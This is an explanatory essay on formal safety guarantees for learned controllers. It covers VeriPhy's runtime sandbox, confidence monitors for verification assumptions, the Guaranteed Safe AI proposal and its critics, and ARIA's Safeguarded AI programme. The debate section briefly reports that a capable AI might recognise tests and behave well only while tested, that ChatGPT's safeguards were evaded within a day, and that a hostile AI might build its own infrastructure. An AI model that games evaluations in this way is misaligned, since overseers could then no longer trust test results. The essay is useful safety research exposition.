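In each round, the sandbox applies a controller monitor to the policy's chosen speed and, after the motors have acted, checks the plant against the new sensor readings. The plant check requires only the condition d ≥ v(ε − t) from the safety proof, which is looser than requiring the exact position that the equations predict. For example, if the robot drives at v = 25 cm/s, ε is 0.22 seconds and the round takes t = 0.18 seconds, the new distance d must be at least 25 × 0.04 = 1 cm. A robot that slid from 50 cm to 30 cm in that round would pass, because it would still be safe. The looser condition keeps false alarms rare. When the check fails, the program reports a violation and leaves the loop, and any recovery code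 that runs afterwards is unverified.

A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. The test d ≥ 5.5 is true if the distance is between 6 and 7 cm and false if it is between 4 and 5 cm. If the distance is known only to be between 5 and 6 cm, the result is unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot. A number too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping round to a negative value, so an overflow cannot disable the threshold as it did in the two-rule policy. Bohrer and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that a test that is true in interval arithmetic is also true of the real numbers inside the intervals.

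CakeML's compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program, except that it may stop if it runs out of memory. CakeML also frees unused memory automatically, and an occasional long clean-up could delay a decision beyond ε. VeriPhy therefore frees memory after every round to make the timing predictable.

KeYmaera X uses a different logic from HOL4, the prover behind CakeML. To connect them, VeriPhy exports the KeYmaera X proof, and a second program rechecks it. Bohrer and colleagues proved this checker sound in Isabelle/HOL. The exported proofs run to about 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the corridor robot takes 6.5 seconds. A bug in the core of KeYmaera X is therefore no longer enough to let a false theorem through.

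### The theorem and what it assumes

The final theorem is about the machine code. It assumes that somebody has proved the model safe, that the code for sensors and motors meets its specification, and that the program has enough memory. Under these assumptions, if the program stops without reporting a violation, the robot is in a safe state. The program may stop after any round, so the theorem covers every round.

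The sandbox's model allows the next sensor reading to be anything that passes the plant check, and does not include the equations of motion. The equations matter because the original proof shows that a robot that obeys them will keep passing the check. An error in the plant model therefore cannot make the theorem false, but it can cause the sandbox to report a violation too late to prevent a collision.

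Bohrer and colleagues list what people still have to trust:

- The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines in total, must be sound. The definitions that people translated by hand from one to the other must also match.
- A hand-written parser reads the exported proof. If it misread the proof, the checker might confirm a different theorem, so the checker prints its conclusion for a person to inspect.
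- A solver decides statements about real-number arithmetic, and nothing checks its answers. Solvers that produce checkable proofs existed, but they could not handle large problems.
- The untrusted policy must not be able to overwrite the sandbox's memory. A policy with a buffer overflow could otherwise change the threshold that is supposed to restrain it.

Sensing is a larger gap in practice. The proof about the CakeML program represents each reading as an interval of zero width, so it assumes exact sensors. The robot's laser can be off by 3 cm and typically detects only about 94% of obstacles, so the theorem does not strictly cover the robot in the experiments. Bohrer and colleagues mention that wider intervals could represent sensor error. With 3 cm on either side, a reading of 8 cm would become the interval from 5 to 11 cm, the test result would be "unknown", and the robot would stop.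 It could drive only at readings of 8.5 cm or more, the same threshold as with an explicit margin for sensor error. Wider intervals would not help if the laser missed an obstacle completely.

### Tests on the robot

The tests used a small commercial robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. In the model, the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, so the software accounts for this distance in the sensor reading. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. In some tests, the obstacle moved.

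Bohrer and colleagues tried two policies. The correct one stopped in time and did not trigger the controller monitor. The faulty one switched to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The check was therefore fast and precise enough to catch a bad policy on cheap hardware, but the remaining distance was less than the laser's largest error.

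In simulation, they also violated the assumptions about the plant, using a maliciously moving obstacle and large sensor disturbances. The plant check detected these violations. According to the caption of the paper's graph, the environment then caused a collision, but according to the text, the fallback controller kept the robot safe. Either outcome is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees nothing after a violation.

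### Neural controllers

VeriPhy can sandbox a neural network without analysing it. But a network that often leaves the control envelope will keep triggering the fallback, and a car that repeatedly brakes hard is safe but not very useful. Teuber and colleagues avoid this by proving before deployment that the network stays inside the envelope.

Teuber and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the closed loop by describing the network as a program in differential dynamic logic that computes exactly the same function, so that the envelope's safety proof can apply to it. The conditions on the network often contain products such as v², because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. Standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so the researchers split each problem into linear ones that enclose the original and use exact arithmetic to discard counterexamples that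 exist only because of the approximation. Their theorem covers most common types of network, and their tool covers ReLU networks.

This result is about real numbers, and it covers the network only as a mathematical description. Later work has addressed some of the remaining links, with fixed-point neural controllers that tolerate rounding, networks defined inside Lean, and verifiers whose proofs a small program can check. These tools have their own definitions of what a network computes. Combining them into one theorem about machine code would require proving that the definitions agree, as Bohrer and colleagues did for their provers.

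### Seven assumptions at one per cent

Some assumptions remain no matter how much of the chain engineers prove, and the doubts about them add up. Suppose that on any one trip, each of seven assumptions has at most a 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is then at most the sum, 7%, so the guarantee applies with a probability of at least 93%, however the failures are related. This lower bound rises to 0.99⁷, or about 93.2%, if the failures are independent, and to 99% if all seven always fail together.

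Dependence matters much more for backups. If two sensors each fail on 1% of trips and the system needs only one, both fail on one trip in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but on one in 100 when they have the same cause. Ariane 501's backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software as the main one.

The 93% is a lower limit on the probability of a safe trip, because a machine can complete a trip safely even when an assumption fails. One weak assumption can lower this limit more than all the others combined. If the assumption about sensors fails on 20% of trips and the other six fail on 1% each, the limit drops to 74%. A perfect compiler would then raise it by only one percentage point.

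Engineers rarely have such numbers. They can count how often a wheel slips or a laser misses a wall, but showing that a rate is below 1% takes hundreds of trials. The rate may also change with the surroundings, as the racing cars' crash rate did when the reflective surfaces were uncovered.

Counting failures cannot give a probability for every assumption. A verifier either has a bug that affects a particular proof or it doesn't, and the answer is the same on every trip that relies on that proof. A 1% chance of such a bug is therefore somebody's degree of belief. The sum also omits any assumption that nobody has thought of.

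### Estimating confidence while the machine runs

A machine can estimate from its latest observations whether each assumption currently holds, instead of relying on a fixed probability. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for combining several such estimates. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded data. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.8. A formula combines the monitors' outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies.

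The simplest formula multiplies the monitors' confidences. Ruchkin and colleagues bounded the error of this formula for two monitors, under several independence conditions. If each monitor's confidence is always within 0.05 of the true probability and the product is 0.9, each confidence must be at least 0.9. Each assumption then holds with a probability of at least 0.85, and both hold with a probability of at least 0.85², or about 72%. A combined confidence of 90% can be considerably too high even when both monitors are good.

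They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. In one, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill within 110 steps. The proof assumes certain combinations of starting position and sensor noise, and the gentler of two possible slopes. In the other, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs one of its fins may get stuck. The monitors check whether the vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded and whether it moves as modelled.

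The table shows how well each method predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case received higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Method | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
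|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state or starting conditions alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of the motion alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked the cases better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors running together, but with the product, separate teams can develop their monitors independently.

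The method worked partly because violated assumptions usually led to failure. When the assumptions did not hold, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. Many proofs make stricter assumptions than safety requires, so monitors of those assumptions would raise many false alarms.

Overconfidence was harder to remove. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for it, which made the product cautious for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The car's motion monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when its confidence was above 90%, where a mistake is most dangerous. They suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

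### Extending the guarantees to more capable AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. The proposal requires three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm. The world model for a learned controller is the plant model, while one for an AI that gives medical advice would have to include human physiology.

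Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Since nobody can predict exactly what people will do, they suggest giving the world model a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The highway proof does this on a small scale by letting the other car brake or accelerate at any moment.

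In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that nobody can make the world model good enough for the threats that matter most. One proposed use is to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

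The model would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. Dickson replies that obtaining the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. He adds that a buyer could not easily confirm that the physical machine is the one described in the proof.

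Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and they give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee and not a false one. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model.
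- Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The formula in the first reply is correct, but the guarantee it gives weakens quickly over time. A machine that decides every 0.22 seconds takes about 16,400 steps in an hour. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee for that hour is only about 19%. A 99% guarantee would need an ε of about 6 in 10 million, and somebody would have to justify that number.

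The second reply is less convincing, because a proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI has to predict only the results of the plan it carries out. The third reply is right that stating assumptions is useful, as the unstated velocity range in Ariane's software showed, but a stated assumption may still be false.

Some of the disagreement is about which claims the proposal makes. A commenter says Dickson's post attacks a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also give much narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens. Such a proof could rely on comparing each order with a list and would not need a model of the human body. But Dickson also quotes a broader example from the same paper, in which the proof would bound the risk of harmful applications of a sequence. His objection is strong only against the broader claim.

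Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also said that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are known. Another commenter answered that nobody has derived how water freezes from those laws alone, and that scientists depend on measurements at larger scales to find usable approximations.

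According to a further comment, a proof can show that a program never overflows a buffer, but proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a model of every system it might contact. When questioned, Omohundro described a more limited aim of protecting software, hardware and cryptography from attacks by AI. His questioner accepted that this could be useful but noted that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure.

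Omohundro also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, so that verification would take little effort. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. Dickson's doubts were about models, specifications and starting data, which better theorem proving does not supply. He had not disputed that AI would help with proofs.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author, describes a way to avoid part of the problem. A tool examines a network that has learned to add numbers and writes a Python program that does the same. The researchers then prove that the program is correct for all numbers. This works well for addition, which has an exact specification and needs no model of the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI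 safety.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications.

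In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to a toolkit for building models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects continue to their scheduled end.

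Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, which share £22 million and will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices.

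Cybersecurity is a promising place to start. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, attackers made sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood the attacks. A program's surroundings also consist largely of other programs, which are easier to model exactly than roads or human bodies.

ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and the prospects for an agreement were poor. The change therefore does not show that guarantees for physical systems are unachievable, but it postpones a large part of the test. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, and describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller with a proof covering their combined behaviour, much like VeriPhy's sandbox. According to the plan, specifications and assumptions will make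 up a growing share of what people have to trust as AI takes over the search for proofs, so part of the programme develops tools to help people find and check hidden assumptions.
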